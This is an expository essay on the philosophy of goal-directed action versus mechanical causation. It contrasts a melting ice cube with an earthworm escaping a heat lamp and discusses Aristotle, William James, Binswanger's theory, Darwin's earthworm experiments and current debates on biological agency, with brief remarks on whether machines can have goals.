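# Goal-directed action and mechanical causation: the ice cube, the earthworm and the artificial agent

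## An ice cube and an earthworm under a heat lamp

Goal-directed action is action that occurs because it tends to bring about a certain result, as when a dog chases a rabbit or a plant turns its leaves to catch more sun. In mechanical causation, outside forces and a thing's physical makeup produce a change without any goal playing a part, as when a rock rolls down a hillside. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether these are two kinds of causation or two ways of describing one kind. The argument now extends to machines, since a thermostat, a robot and a computer program can all behave as though they had goals.

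Teleology means explaining a thing or an action by the end it serves. The philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word in 1728, as Ernst von Glasersfeld notes in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), though the practice is far older. The usual alternative is to cite an efficient cause, which is whatever brings an event about, such as a push, a current or a chemical reaction. Many scientists distrust teleology because it seems to let the future affect the present, a problem that any account of goals has to avoid. If a worm crawls in order to be cool, but becomes cool only after crawling, the coolness came too late to make it crawl.

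An ice cube on a tray under a heat lamp absorbs heat and melts into a puddle. An earthworm in the same spot under the same lamp contracts, turns and crawls until it is out of the beam. If someone moves the lamp over it again, it crawls away again, perhaps in another direction. The same heat starts both events, and neither breaks any law of physics. Yet we say that the lamp melted the ice, but not that it crawled the worm. The worm did the crawling, and it seems to have done so for its own sake.

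The comparison between an ice cube and an earthworm has no known printed source, but similar comparisons exist. *Written in Stone* (2014), a book about physics and free will, has one chapter on what distinguishes a person from a leaf in the wind and another on what distinguishes a person from a worm or a calculator. The second chapter groups the worm with the machine, which shows that the line between goal-directed action and mechanical causation can be drawn in more than one place.

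The example is persuasive partly because it combines three differences. The worm uses its own energy, changes its route until it escapes the heat, and can die. The ice melts where it lies, with energy from the lamp, and has nothing to lose. Something else could have one of the worm's features without the others, so anyone who argues from the worm to a conclusion about that thing has to say which feature the argument depends on.

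### Where the energy comes from

Melting one gram of ice at 0 °C takes about 334 joules, so melting a 20-gram cube takes about 6,680 joules, all of which comes from outside the cube. The amount of ice that melts is proportional to the heat it absorbs. If the cube absorbs heat at 10 watts (10 joules a second), it melts in about 668 seconds, a little over eleven minutes. At 20 watts, it melts in half the time.

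The worm also absorbs heat from the lamp, but its muscles run on chemical energy from food it has already digested, not on heat. A milligram of carbohydrate releases about 17 joules when an animal's body burns it. The worm therefore has the energy to crawl before the lamp is switched on, and a worm with no fuel left would not crawl, however strong the lamp. The lamp triggers the crawling and may also affect its pace, because the chemistry of a cold-blooded animal speeds up as the animal warms. But there is no fixed ratio between the joules the worm absorbs and the centimetres it crawls.

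Action of this sort is self-generated, meaning that the agent holds and releases the energy that powers it, and the stimulus only sets it off. In *The Biological Basis of Teleological Concepts* (1990), which builds on the ideas of the novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand, the philosopher Harry Binswanger treats self-produced movement as the most conspicuous difference between living things and dead or inanimate ones. According to *Goal-Causation*, Marsha Enright's critical commentary on the book (1995), he holds that a non-conscious living action has three immediate causes: fuel, a "directive mechanism" that controls the use of the fuel, and a stimulus that triggers the action. In the worm these would be digested food, the nerves and muscles, and the lamp. For the ice cube, the lamp both triggers the melting and supplies the energy for it.

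Stored energy alone is not enough to give something a goal, though. A set mousetrap holds energy in its spring, and a touch far too weak to swing the bar will release it, but nobody credits the trap with a goal of its own. The worm does differ from the trap in that it got its energy by feeding, whereas a person put the energy into the spring. But that difference concerns how each got its energy, so an argument that uses it relies on more than the fact that the energy was inside.

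### Varying the means

William James made variation central to the distinction between goal-directed action and mechanical causation in his *Principles of Psychology* (1890), in a passage that *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, quotes at length. Iron filings fly through the air to a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they stick to the card and stay there. Romeo also moves straight toward Juliet if nothing is in the way, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds a way round. In James's other example, air bubbles rising through a pail of water are trapped for good by an upturned jar, while a frog under the jar explores until it finds the brim and then comes up outside. James concluded that the filings' path is fixed and accident decides whether it leads to the end, whereas the lover's end is fixed and his path can change without limit.

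Reaching the same result by many routes does not by itself show that something is acting toward a goal. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, by a path that depends on where it started. But if a small ridge is in its way, the marble may come to rest above it, since it cannot climb even a little in order to get further down. James's frog, by contrast, swims down, away from the surface, when it has to do so before it can come up. The worm has the same sort of freedom if it will back into the heat for a moment to get past a pebble at the edge of the lit patch.

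James offered his contrast as a test for the presence of mind. The worm example does not require such a test, because we can accept that the worm varies its route toward a cooler place without deciding whether it has a mind.

The behaviourists, who dominated American psychology in the decades after James, would have resisted even the smaller claim. Ivan Pavlov and John B. Watson explained what animals do as reflexes, in which a stimulus produces a response much as a push produces a motion. On that view, the lamp causes the worm to crawl, and the explanation needs no mention of ends. An experiment by D. A. Macfarlane, a student of the psychologist Edward Tolman, challenged this view. Macfarlane taught rats to swim through a maze for food and then installed a raised floor, so that they had to wade. Wading takes different movements from swimming and produces different sensations. If the rats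 had learned a chain of responses to specific stimuli, they should have had to relearn the maze, but after a single run they did as well as before. They had evidently learned where the food was and could use various movements to get there.

An earthworm's withdrawal from heat may be much closer to a reflex than the rats' behavior was. But the experiment's method is still useful for testing both animals and machines. We can take away the usual means of reaching a result and see whether the animal or machine reaches it anyway.

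### Something to lose

The ice cube lasts indefinitely in a freezer without doing anything, but the worm has to act to survive wherever it is. Even in cool, damp soil, it dies if it stops feeding, breathing or keeping its skin moist. Binswanger calls this dependence of a thing's continued existence on its own actions "conditionality". He concludes that organisms have needs, meaning conditions they must act to satisfy in order to continue existing.

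Conditionality requires more than fragility. The lamp destroys the ice cube, so the cube is fragile, but it could not have done anything to prevent this. Binswanger says only that inanimate things do not *in general* depend on their own actions to survive, and he defers the apparent counterexamples to later chapters. Some writers go further and hold that only a thing that can perish has goals.

Rand had tied goals to survival more directly. In a passage that the Ayn Rand Lexicon reprints under *Goal-Directed Action*, she calls the automatic functions of living things goal-directed because by their nature they result in the preservation of the organism's life. She adds that she does not mean conscious purpose or any teleological principle at work in insentient nature. Michael Huemer, in his *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, objects that the actions of living things have many results,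 including the reproduction of genes and, in animals, body heat. He asks why survival should be the goal rather than one of those.

The objection is a good one, as the worm shows. Its crawl takes it out of the heat, but also leaves a trail of slime on the tray and might bring it within reach of a bird. All three are results of the crawl, so if only the escape is a goal, being a result cannot be what makes it one. This is why the definition at the start of this section requires the action to occur *because* it tends to bring the result about. The hard part is explaining that "because", which Binswanger does in terms of the survival value of past instances of the goal.

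The worm is also subject to ordinary physics. Suppose someone holds it in place under the lamp. The lamp heats it just as it heated the ice, and its skin loses water, which absorbs roughly 2.4 kilojoules of heat for each gram that evaporates. An earthworm breathes through its moist skin, so drying out will suffocate it. It may squirm all the while, and the squirming is action, but the drying is as mechanical as the melting. The distinction is therefore between kinds of change, and both kinds can occur in one animal at the same time.

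### Aristotle's causes

Aristotle supplied most of the vocabulary for this dispute. In the second book of the *Physics* he lists four kinds of cause. A statue's material cause is its bronze, and its formal cause is its shape or definition. An efficient cause is the primary source of a change or of a coming to rest. A final cause is that for the sake of which a thing happens, as when a man goes for walks for the sake of his health. The efficient causes of the worm's crawl include the lamp and the worm's nerves and muscles. The crawl's final cause, if it has one, is safety from the heat.

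"Cause" is a slightly misleading translation. According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, most scholars think "explanatory factor" would be closer to the Greek. The difference matters because two explanatory factors need not compete. Bertrand Russell, whom von Glasersfeld quotes, said that when we ask why something happened, we may want to know what purpose it served or what earlier circumstances produced it. Russell thought experience had shown that only the second question led to scientific knowledge. Von Glasersfeld replies that goal-directed behaviour never involved the future acting on the past. Someone looking for mislaid car keys draws on past experience, and the future event of finding them plays no part in moving him.

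Aristotle also held that natural things contain their own source of motion and rest. A bed or a coat does not, except insofar as it happens to be made of natural material. Weiss (1948), in *Aristotle's Teleology and Uexküll's Theory of Living Nature*, traces Aristotle's teleology to the second book of the *Physics*, which draws this distinction and treats nature itself as a cause. At first glance, the distinction seems to fit the heat lamp case, with the worm moving from within and the ice from without.

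But Aristotle counts earth and water among natural things, so he thinks the ice cube has an inner source of motion too, which shows itself when the cube falls. Wattles writes in *Teleology Past and Present* that, for Aristotle, purpose is implicit in the nature of things and everything has a natural function. Later, in the eighth book, Aristotle argues that animals move themselves but heavy bodies, strictly speaking, do not, because they cannot start or stop themselves. He also allows that something in the surroundings often prompts an animal to move, as the lamp prompts the worm.

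### Inanimate, vegetative and conscious processes

For human action, the worry that a future end would have to cause a present action is fairly easy to answer. Tom Radcliffe (1994), in *Analysis of Purposeful Action*, explains Binswanger's version of the answer with a man who drinks beer to get drunk. The man gets drunk only later, but he already wants to get drunk and believes that beer will do it before he starts drinking. This desire and belief are the efficient cause, and the end he has in view is the final cause. Both descriptions fit the same facts.

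An earthworm may have no beliefs or desires, so this solution may not apply to it. Binswanger introduces the problem through a history in which people first explained all of nature by purposes like their own, and took a storm to be the anger of the clouds. They then learned to distinguish living things from lifeless ones, and later to distinguish the actions of living things that consciousness directs from those it does not. This leaves three classes. A thunderstorm is an inanimate process, and once we recognise this we stop asking what it is for. A dog chasing a rabbit acts consciously. Its perception of the rabbit starts and guides the chase, and it cannot follow if it loses both sight and scent of the rabbit. The healing of a wound is what he calls a vegetative action, which a living body carries out without direction from consciousness, and it continues just as well during sleep.

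Binswanger reserves "purposeful" for conscious action toward an end the agent has in view, and calls a non-conscious purpose a contradiction in terms. The agent does not need words or concepts. A dog that feels hungry, smells food and goes to eat it acts purposefully, and so does a man who eats to please his host, although the man also grasps his end in the abstract. "Goal-directed" is a wider term that covers purposeful action and allows for goals the agent does not know about. For Binswanger, the central issue is whether processes such as wound-healing are really goal-directed.

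How to classify the worm's crawl depends on whether the worm feels the heat and whether that feeling guides it, which is hard to find out. If the feeling does guide it, the crawl may be purposeful in the way the dog's meal is; otherwise it is vegetative. The claim that the worm acts toward a goal does not depend on the answer. A robot has no obvious place among the three classes, since Binswanger's inanimate class consists of natural processes. *The Biological Basis of Teleological Concepts* treats whether machines can act toward goals as a separate question.

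Other writers use these words differently. Samir Okasha, a philosopher at Bristol, distinguishes several settings in which biologists attribute goals, including a debate about whether non-human animals are capable of "goal-directed behavior" at all. The phrase must mean something narrower in that debate, since otherwise a worm's crawl would settle it. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also require more than Binswanger's wide term suggests. Their minimal requirements for genuine teleological behaviour include that the system initiates an action in relation to a goal, and that it compensates for disturbances or switches strategy on the way. They ground goals in the system's self-maintenance, so their account requires something close to all three of the worm's advantages over the ice.

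### What "mechanistic" can mean

The natural contrast between a mechanistic ice cube and a non-mechanistic worm is ambiguous, because "mechanistic" has at least three senses. It can mean that something pushes the thing from outside, that the working of its parts explains what it does, as gears explain the movement of a clock's hands, or that no goal plays a part. Melting is mechanistic in all three senses, which makes the ice a clear example but also hides the ambiguity. The worm's crawl is powered from inside, so it isn't mechanistic in the first sense, but nerves and muscles explain it, so it is mechanistic in the second. Neither fact shows whether the worm has a goal.

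Many bad arguments slip from one sense to another. Some people note that the worm is only nerves and muscles obeying chemistry and conclude that it has no goal, while others are sure it has a goal and conclude that chemistry must leave something out. Ralph Ellis avoids both mistakes in *Enactivism and the New Teleology* (2014). He distinguishes action from mere reaction by whether the system organises itself, and he claims no exception to efficient causation. Binswanger, one of the firmest defenders of the worm's goal-directedness, avoids both mistakes too. In the lines Enright quotes, he holds that only efficient causes have any causal power and that teleological explanation of vegetative action is a less detailed form of ordinary mechanical explanation.

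The ambiguity also appears in writing about artificial intelligence. In *Why AI's Biggest Problem May Be Its Own Rhetoric*, Walter Donway (2026) contrasts a "billiard-ball model" of causation with an older view, associated with Aristotle, on which causality is rooted in the nature of the thing that acts. He argues that talk of "agentic" machines assumes that the human mind is a mechanism. But the ice cube's nature matters too. It melts at 0 °C because it is ice, while a pebble under the same lamp would only get warm. Donway's argument depends on human volition, our power to direct our own thinking by choice. An earthworm presumably lacks that power, so the argument leaves open whether a machine could have simpler goals like the worm's.

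Enright dislikes applying the word "mechanism" to living things. Machines, she writes, generally move in a straight line toward ends that people have set, whereas a plant will grow one way and then another until it gets round a rock to the light. She also suspects Binswanger of circular reasoning, because he explains goal-directedness by a "directive mechanism" and the organism's "organization", and both terms seem to her to imply a goal already. Her objection applies more to his wording than to his substance. A physiologist could replace "directive mechanism" with a list of which nerve endings respond to heat and which muscles they drive, without mentioning a goal. But the list would not explain why earthworms have that wiring rather than wiring that kept them under the lamp.

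## How the earthworm moves away, and what its goal explains

A complete list of the events between the lamplight reaching the worm and the worm crawling away would contain only efficient causes. Anyone who says the worm also has a goal has to say what the goal explains that the list does not.

### From warm skin to crawling

Physiologists know less about how earthworms detect heat than about how they detect light. In many animals, the nerve endings that respond to heat carry channel proteins that open as they warm. Charged atoms then flow into the cell and start an electrical signal. Free nerve endings in the worm's skin probably work similarly. Earthworms also avoid bright light, and an ordinary heat lamp gives off light as well as heat, so an experimenter studying heat alone would use an infrared source.

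The signal reaches a nerve cord that runs along the worm's underside, with a cluster of nerve cells in each segment. A sudden, strong stimulus can excite giant fibres that run the length of the cord and carry signals at tens of metres per second, so the whole worm shortens almost at once. Crawling is slower and depends on two layers of muscle. The outer layer runs round the body. When it contracts, it squeezes the fluid inside a segment, making the segment long and thin. The inner layer runs lengthwise and makes the segment short and thick when it contracts. Small bristles grip the ground where the body is thick and let go where it is thin. Waves of contraction passing from head to tail move the worm forward. A large earthworm advances two or three centimetres with each wave and makes roughly seven to ten waves a minute, so it can reach the edge of a heated patch five centimetres away in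 ten to twenty seconds.

In the late nineteenth century, the zoologist Benedict Friedländer cut a worm in two and joined the halves with thread. The rear half still crawled in step with the front half. As the front half moved, it pulled on the thread, which stretched the rear half and triggered its next contraction. Friedländer also found that the wave of contraction could pass between halves connected only by the nerve cord. Stretch and nerve signals can therefore each pass the wave along, and neither requires any part of the worm to have a plan of the whole movement.

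Steering is almost as simple. Staddon's chapter *Direct Orientation and Feedback* describes how a maggot turns away from a light. The maggot swings its head from side to side as it crawls, and a rise in brightness during a swing triggers further swings until it faces away from the source. An experimenter can trick it by switching an overhead light on whenever it turns one way and off whenever it turns the other. The maggot then heads in the direction associated with dimmer light, even if this takes it somewhere brighter overall. It has no long-term memory with which to detect that its situation is getting worse. Staddon lists earthworms among the animals that orient themselves this way, though he adds that nobody has fully worked out the details for any of them. If a worm steers away from heat in the same way, it only needs to compare how warm it is now with how warm it was a moment ago.

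In the muscles, the nerve signal releases calcium, which lets a motor protein pull on neighbouring filaments. The protein gets its energy by splitting ATP, a molecule that cells make with energy from food. Once the worm is out of the beam, its skin cools, the signals weaken and the crawling slows or stops. The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* reprints a passage in which the biologist E. S. Russell says that goal-directed action normally stops when it reaches its goal and usually continues when it does not. The state of the worm's skin explains why it does both.

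The physiology explains why the worm starts, how it moves, where it turns and when it stops, but not why warm skin is connected to withdrawal in the first place.

### Leaves, paper triangles and a T-shaped maze

Although this mechanism is simple, Charles Darwin thought earthworms' behaviour was flexible. In *The Formation of Vegetable Mould through the Action of Worms* (1881), he examined how they plug the mouths of their burrows with leaves. A broad leaf jams if the worm pulls it in by the wide end. Darwin took 227 withered leaves out of burrows and found that worms had drawn in 181 by or near the tip, 20 by the base and 26 by the middle. But the base of a rhododendron leaf is often narrower than its tip, and worms had drawn in about two-thirds of these leaves by the base.

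Worms might have inherited a habit for familiar leaves, so Darwin also tested them with 303 long triangles of writing paper, rubbed with fat to keep them stiff in the damp. The long sides measured three inches and the bases either one inch or half an inch. Worms drew in 62 per cent of the triangles by the point, 15 per cent by the middle and 23 per cent by the base. If they had seized the paper at random, they would have favoured the wide end, since the half of a triangle nearer its base has three-quarters of its area. The worms also didn't seem to have tried the wide end first, because most of the triangles they drew in by the point had no creases or dirt at the base. Darwin concluded that worms can form a rough notion of an object's shape and deserve to be called intelligent.

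One of Darwin's own results fits this conclusion badly. A pine leaf is a pair of needles joined at the base, and a worm that pulled it in by one needle would leave the other sticking out across the hole. Worms drew pine leaves in by the base, which avoids this problem, but they still nearly always chose the base when Darwin removed the problem by fastening the two tips together. Later zoologists, among them Elise Hanel in 1904 and Otto Mangold between the 1920s and the 1950s, attributed more of the behaviour to taste and to trial and error. The tip of a leaf differs chemically from its stalk, and a worm that lets go whenever a leaf jams will end up with more leaves the right way round. However, taste cannot explain why worms preferred the pointed end of paper triangles, and their clean bases count against trial and error, so Darwin's critics have not accounted for all of his data.

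Robert Yerkes, an American psychologist, asked in 1912 whether a worm could learn. He used a T-shaped passage. One arm led to a dark, damp chamber, while in the other the worm crossed sandpaper and then received an electric shock. Most of his evidence came from a single manure worm, which he gave a few trials a day for several months. He reported that between 20 and 100 trials were enough to change its behaviour, and that it came to turn fairly reliably toward the damp chamber. He then cut off its first few segments, including the brain. The worm still turned the way he had trained it to, and lost the habit only as a new head grew.

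One worm is very little evidence, but Lorenz Heck trained others in 1920 and found that they could also learn the turn, even without a brain, although some needed well over a hundred trials. When he moved the shock to the other arm, they learned the new turn faster than the old one. But frightened earthworms give off a mucus that other worms avoid, and in 1975 Rosenkoetter and Boice showed that such traces affect which arm of a maze a worm chooses. Some of what looked like learning in the earlier experiments may therefore have been a response to smells left on the floor. This doubt does not apply to an experiment published in 1959, in which Ratner and Miller paired a vibration with a bright light and their worms came to draw back at the vibration alone.

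Earthworms can therefore change what they do in response to experience, but slowly and within narrow limits. None of these experiments tested, as Macfarlane's did with rats, whether the animal could reach the same place by other movements when it was prevented from using its usual ones. The worm kept its habit without its brain, which suggests that Yerkes had taught it which way to turn rather than where the damp chamber was. If the worm's crawl is goal-directed, the explanation should not depend on the worm being clever.

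### The survival value of past escapes

Binswanger's answer, which does not depend on cleverness, distinguishes an action's proximate causes from its ultimate cause. The proximate causes are the fuel, the directive mechanism and the triggering stimulus. The mechanism's organisation determines what will and will not trigger it, and he calls these conditions its "terms of operation". The ultimate cause is whatever explains why the fuel and the mechanism exist and why the mechanism has those terms. According to Binswanger, that is the benefit that past instances of the goal brought to the organism or its ancestors in similar circumstances.

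*Goal-Causation and Natural Selection* (Thomas, 1995) quotes his short definition from page 117 of the book. Under this definition, a goal-directed action is self-generated and "caused by the survival value of past instances of its goal". A commentary in the online archive Find Enlightenment explains the need for self-generation with the example of a man who dives off a cliff. He wants to fall, but once he has jumped he will fall whatever he wants, so his desire does not cause his falling. He uses gravity much as an organism uses chemical reactions. Without the survival-value requirement, every result of a self-generated action would be a goal, including the worm's trail of slime.

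Past benefits can reach the present in two ways. In what Binswanger calls ontogenetic selection, an organism's own earlier actions have kept it alive to act again. Suppose that someone moves the lamp over the worm a second time. The worm is there to crawl away partly because it crawled away before. In genetic selection, the actions of ancestors helped them to survive and reproduce, so that their descendants exist and have inherited the mechanism. Thomas gives the whole pattern as a chain, which Binswanger draws as a spiral:

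action 1 → goal 1 → survival 1 → action 2 → goal 2 → …

For the worm, action 1 is an earlier crawl out of drying heat, goal 1 is reaching cool, damp ground, and survival 1 is staying alive with moist skin. Survival preserves the nerves and muscles that carry out action 2. Each arrow runs from an earlier event to a later one, so this afternoon's crawl is caused by other worms having reached cool ground, perhaps millions of years ago, and not by this worm reaching it this afternoon.

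A simple calculation shows how such a benefit can be a cause. Suppose that one worm in a hundred inherits wiring that turns it away from hot ground, and that these worms leave 1.1 surviving offspring for every one that other worms leave. If offspring always inherit the wiring, the ratio of turners to others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. The two kinds become equal in number after ln 99 ÷ ln 1.1 generations, or about 48. If the wiring made no difference to survival, the ratio would not tend to grow. The worm under the lamp probably has its wiring because earlier worms with the same wiring stayed cool and damp.

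For these reasons Binswanger counts goal-causation as a form of efficient causation. In a passage under *Final Causation* in the Ayn Rand Lexicon, Rand writes that Aristotelian final causation applies only to a conscious being. Binswanger respects that limit, since on his view no future state causes a non-conscious action. He models his account on human purpose, where a man imagines a future meal from memories of past ones. In both conscious and non-conscious action, earlier experience or receipt of a benefit produces the present action.

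According to Khawaja (1995), in *BBTC, Chapter 5*, conscious and non-conscious actions have "value-significance" in common. An action has it when its goal is good for the agent. Binswanger explains this good by the agent's needs, and those needs by what the agent requires to survive. He therefore defines a goal as a condition that an organism seeks because it can satisfy the organism's own survival requirements. Feeding, breathing and crawling make up the worm's life, as Khawaja says of an amoeba's actions, and doing them properly lets the worm go on doing them, so survival is not a further product of these actions.

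The theory also covers actions that fail. If the heated area is too wide for the worm to leave, its crawl still has a goal, because earlier successful escapes caused the crawl. A theory that located the cause in the future could not explain this case, because the worm never reaches cool ground.

The theory is less clear about what the goal is. The crawl takes the worm somewhere cooler, which keeps its skin moist, which maintains its oxygen supply, and all three effects helped past worms. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) show in *Mistakes in action* that the trigger of an action and its benefit are often different things. A blood clot forms in response to injury, but platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, have no receptor for injury. They respond to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that a damaged vessel exposes. Hill and colleagues call such a sign a marker,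 and point out that anything that relies on markers can make mistakes. If warmth is the worm's marker for drying out, the worm will also crawl away from warmth in air too humid to dry it out. Binswanger's definition classifies that crawl as goal-directed too, but the definition gives no basis for deciding whether the goal is to escape warmth, stay moist or get oxygen.

### Whether anything is added to mechanism

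Rick Minto, a commentator who shares much of Binswanger's philosophy, thinks that the theory concedes too much to mechanism. In *Alternative Positions on Vegatative Action*, Minto (1994) quotes Binswanger calling teleological causation a complex form of mechanical causation and saying that the difference is one of perspective. Minto replies that a difference of perspective lies in how we explain things, not in the things themselves. If a cell dividing is only a more complicated mechanical process than a rock rolling down a hill, he argues, calling it teleological describes nothing further in the cell.

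Minto is right about the word "perspective", but Binswanger's theory is stronger than that word suggests. The worm's wiring exists because earlier worms crawled out of the heat. Rolling downhill has no such role in explaining why any part of the rock exists. This difference in their histories would remain even if nobody ever explained either of them. Thomas makes a related point about mitochondria, the structures that produce most of an animal cell's ATP. Binswanger holds that we cannot explain why they continue to exist without mentioning how their ATP has contributed to survival. Thomas accepts that a computer with full knowledge could simulate a bacterium from physics and chemistry alone, but the persistence of that particular structure would still need a higher-level explanation.

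### First occurrences and new actions

Enright raises a different problem, which is how an organism first managed an action that counts as goal-directed because it worked before. She asks whether Binswanger thinks the history of life is "one long series of felicitous accidents", and finds it too unlikely that chance mutations produced something like the eye. The Nature Institute's *Natural Selection and the Purposes of Life* similarly criticizes evolutionary theory in general for using natural selection to explain how useful traits survive and spread, while assuming that they arise.

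The usual reply is that chance supplies the variations, but selection makes some combinations of them far more likely. Suppose a useful structure requires two mutations, each of which occurs in one birth in a million. Both will occur together by chance in only one birth in a trillion. But if the first is useful by itself and spreads through a population with ten million births per generation, then in each generation the second will occur in about ten worms that already have the first. The eye required far more than two steps, but the same reasoning applies as long as each step brought some benefit.

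This answers the worry about improbability, but it leaves Binswanger with an odd result. The first worm to inherit the wiring crawled out of the heat by the same mechanism as its descendants and with the same benefit. Yet there were no past instances of the goal to cause its crawl, so on his definition the crawl was not goal-directed. Selected-effect theories, which explain a trait's function by its past selection, have the same consequence. Binswanger could say that the worm's general ability to crawl already had a history, and that only the connection to heat was new. That makes the result easier to accept, but the first worm's crawl out of the heat still doesn't count as goal-directed.

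Enright's complaint about novelty goes further than first occurrences. A dog seeks affection before anyone has patted it, and animals explore before they know what they will find. She thinks a theory on which organisms repeat what worked before misses the inventiveness of life. Binswanger can reply that past success explains a mechanism, which can produce movements that no earlier animal made, so a new action need not copy an old one. No ancestor of Yerkes's worm had met an electrode beyond a strip of sandpaper. If the worm learned to avoid it, it did so because worms inherit a capacity to change their behaviour after harm, which presumably had benefits in the past. The same reply works for a dog's curiosity.

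Enright proposes that the goal of a non-conscious action is always to fulfil the organism's present needs. A present need exists before the action, so the explanation does not depend on the future. But a need alone does not move muscles. A worm in soil containing a poison it cannot detect needs to leave as much as a worm under a heat lamp does, yet it stays where it is because its need is not connected to a mechanism that would move it. Enright does not explain where such connections come from, but Binswanger does.

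Enright's charge of circularity also fails, at least for the worm. The worm's directive mechanism consists of nerve endings, head swings and waves of contraction, each of which can be described without mentioning a goal.

### Reproduction and ageing

Thomas agrees with most of the theory but doubts that individual survival explains as much as Binswanger claims. Most evolutionary biologists think selection favours the spread of genes rather than the survival of the individual. Binswanger answers that any improvement in reproduction must show up in the existence of individual offspring. Thomas accepts this and is surprised by how much Binswanger can explain with it. He is more troubled by ageing, because bodies seem to have a built-in decline that starts after they have been able to reproduce, as though selection had favoured decline because it stops one generation competing with the next.

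Ageing is probably the weaker of his two examples. Few biologists now think that bodies age to make room for their young. Peter Medawar argued in 1952 that selection does little to remove mutations that cause harm late in life, because by then most carriers have reproduced or died of something else. George Williams added in 1957 that selection can favour a gene that helps an organism early in life and harms it later. On either theory, ageing is a side effect with no goal, so Binswanger does not have to find one.

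Reproduction is a harder case, because mating does nothing to keep either worm alive. Common earthworms mate on the surface at night, often for more than an hour, where predators can reach them. *Biological agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne, 2025), a critique of the idea that all organisms are agents, gives a more extreme example. Male antechinuses, which are small marsupials, mate so frantically that their bodies break down, and they die soon after the breeding season. Males that researchers kept away from females lived longer.

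Genetic selection can explain this behaviour, since each male exists because his father mated. But mating produced sons without helping the fathers survive, so it conflicts with Binswanger's requirement that a goal should serve the survival needs of the organism that acts. He can drop the requirement and let "survival value" cover whatever helped later carriers of the mechanism to exist, or he can keep it and deny that mating has a goal. The first option is much more plausible, though it means giving up Rand's claim that an organism's physical functions all aim at maintaining its own life. Hill and colleagues also accept that not every goal is a survival goal, and give self-sacrifice as an example. The worm's escape from heat doesn't require this choice, because it helps the worm both to survive and to reproduce.

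### The biologists' objection

Some biologists and philosophers now claim much more for organisms than Binswanger did. They hold that every living thing has agency, a capacity for goal-directed and self-determining activity, and some add that neither mechanism nor natural selection can explain it. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* (2024) attributes the long neglect of this idea to the mechanistic thinking that has spread since the seventeenth century. In its account, some thinkers located agency in a divine engineer and others reduced it to the working of parts, so neither group treated the organism itself as active.

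DiFrisco and Gawne reject the whole programme. They argue that an organism's capacity for goal-directed behaviour does not explain anything in biology, but is a result of evolution that itself needs explaining. In most organisms, they hold, natural selection and the feedback mechanisms it has produced explain this capacity. The ability to set new and arbitrary goals is a different, psychological capacity that only some animals have. They therefore see nothing common to yeast, ferns and mammals that only "agency" could explain. Quanta Magazine (2026) also reports DiFrisco's worry that applying a psychological concept to all life tacitly suggests self-awareness.

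Their case against inferring goals from behaviour is especially strong. One proposal is that a system has a goal if it reaches the same end from many starting points and returns to its course after a disturbance. But animals reach death from many starting points, and medicine only delays it, yet nobody concludes that death is their goal. If a stem cell fails to develop and dies, we could say its goal was to die as easily as we could say it was to develop. A claim about goals has to rest on something besides what the system ends up doing, or it only redescribes the outcome.

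The science writer Philip Ball, in *DiFrisco and Gawne response*, objects that DiFrisco and Gawne treat the boldest claims about agency as the only ones. He agrees that agency arises from molecular, developmental and evolutionary mechanisms, but thinks it is real. Freezing and boiling arise from interactions between molecules, yet we consider them real. The analogy shows that something can be real even though smaller things explain it, but it does not yet show that agency explains anything. Physicists can use the concept of a phase transition to predict how a substance they have never frozen will behave, and a defender of agency needs to offer similar predictions.

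Binswanger agrees with the critics more than the title of his theory suggests, because he too explains goal-directedness by past selection. Their objection does apply to one use of his conclusion. Saying that the worm crawls away because it is goal-directed is no better than saying that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. But the objection does not apply to the claim that the worm crawls away from heat because doing so kept earlier worms moist, since that claim names a particular benefit and could be false. If worms from places where warm ground is always wet withdrew just as strongly, we would have some reason to suspect that another danger of heat, such as tissue damage, had shaped the response.

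Hill and colleagues would still object that the theory combines two questions, what goal-directed activity is and what explains it, when science should answer the first before settling the second. Some birds sing from a genetic programme and others learn their song, so a definition of birdsong that required one or the other would decide by philosophy what researchers ought to find out by observation. Binswanger builds an explanation into his definition of goal-directed activity for the reason DiFrisco and Gawne give, that behaviour alone does not determine which result is the goal. But on his definition, no amount of watching something can tell us whether it has a goal.

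Goals may have a more modest use in any case. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, argue that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter and need less computation than step-by-step ones, and that they can suggest hypotheses about how something works. They also warn that such explanations may leave things out. We can predict that the worm will leave the lit patch if we know only that it avoids heat, but to predict that it will turn left, we also need to know how it swings its head.

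### Three uses of goal talk

The disagreement arises partly because biologists use "goal" to mean different things. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) distinguishes three contexts and reaches a different conclusion about each.

In the mid-twentieth century, biologists and philosophers argued about the apparent purposefulness of living processes, from the growth of embryos to the migration of salmon. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed if it has an end point and an evolved program guides it there. The program exists before the process starts, so the future does not cause it. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that a knee jerk is also programmed, yet nobody thinks it has a goal. He identified goal-directed processes by their flexible and persistent behaviour instead. Okasha objects to Mayr's account because genes respond too much to their surroundings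 to be a fixed set of instructions, and to Nagel's because the same behaviour is compatible with many different goals. He suspects that we group these processes together mainly because they all remind us of someone trying to do something. If they really have something in common, he thinks the best candidate is an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the end point and helps to bring it about.

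The earthworm might fail that test. If it steers by comparing its present warmth with its warmth a moment ago, it may contain nothing that stands for cool, damp ground. It would then have a goal under Binswanger's theory, which is based on where the mechanism came from, but not under Okasha's suggestion, which is based on what the mechanism contains.

Researchers who study animal minds use "goal-directed" more narrowly, for behaviour that comes from something like beliefs and desires. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson tests for this with a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. He makes the food unattractive to the rat and then sees whether it goes on pressing. If it does, the pressing is only a habit. One could test Yerkes's worm in a similar way by making the damp chamber worthless to it, perhaps by keeping the worm in waterlogged soil, and seeing whether it still turned that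 way. Okasha thinks some animals probably have goals in this sense, but that appearances can mislead. *Portia* spiders take long detours to reach their prey, as though they had planned the route, but experiments show that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view. Darwin's worms, with their paper triangles, may be a similar case.

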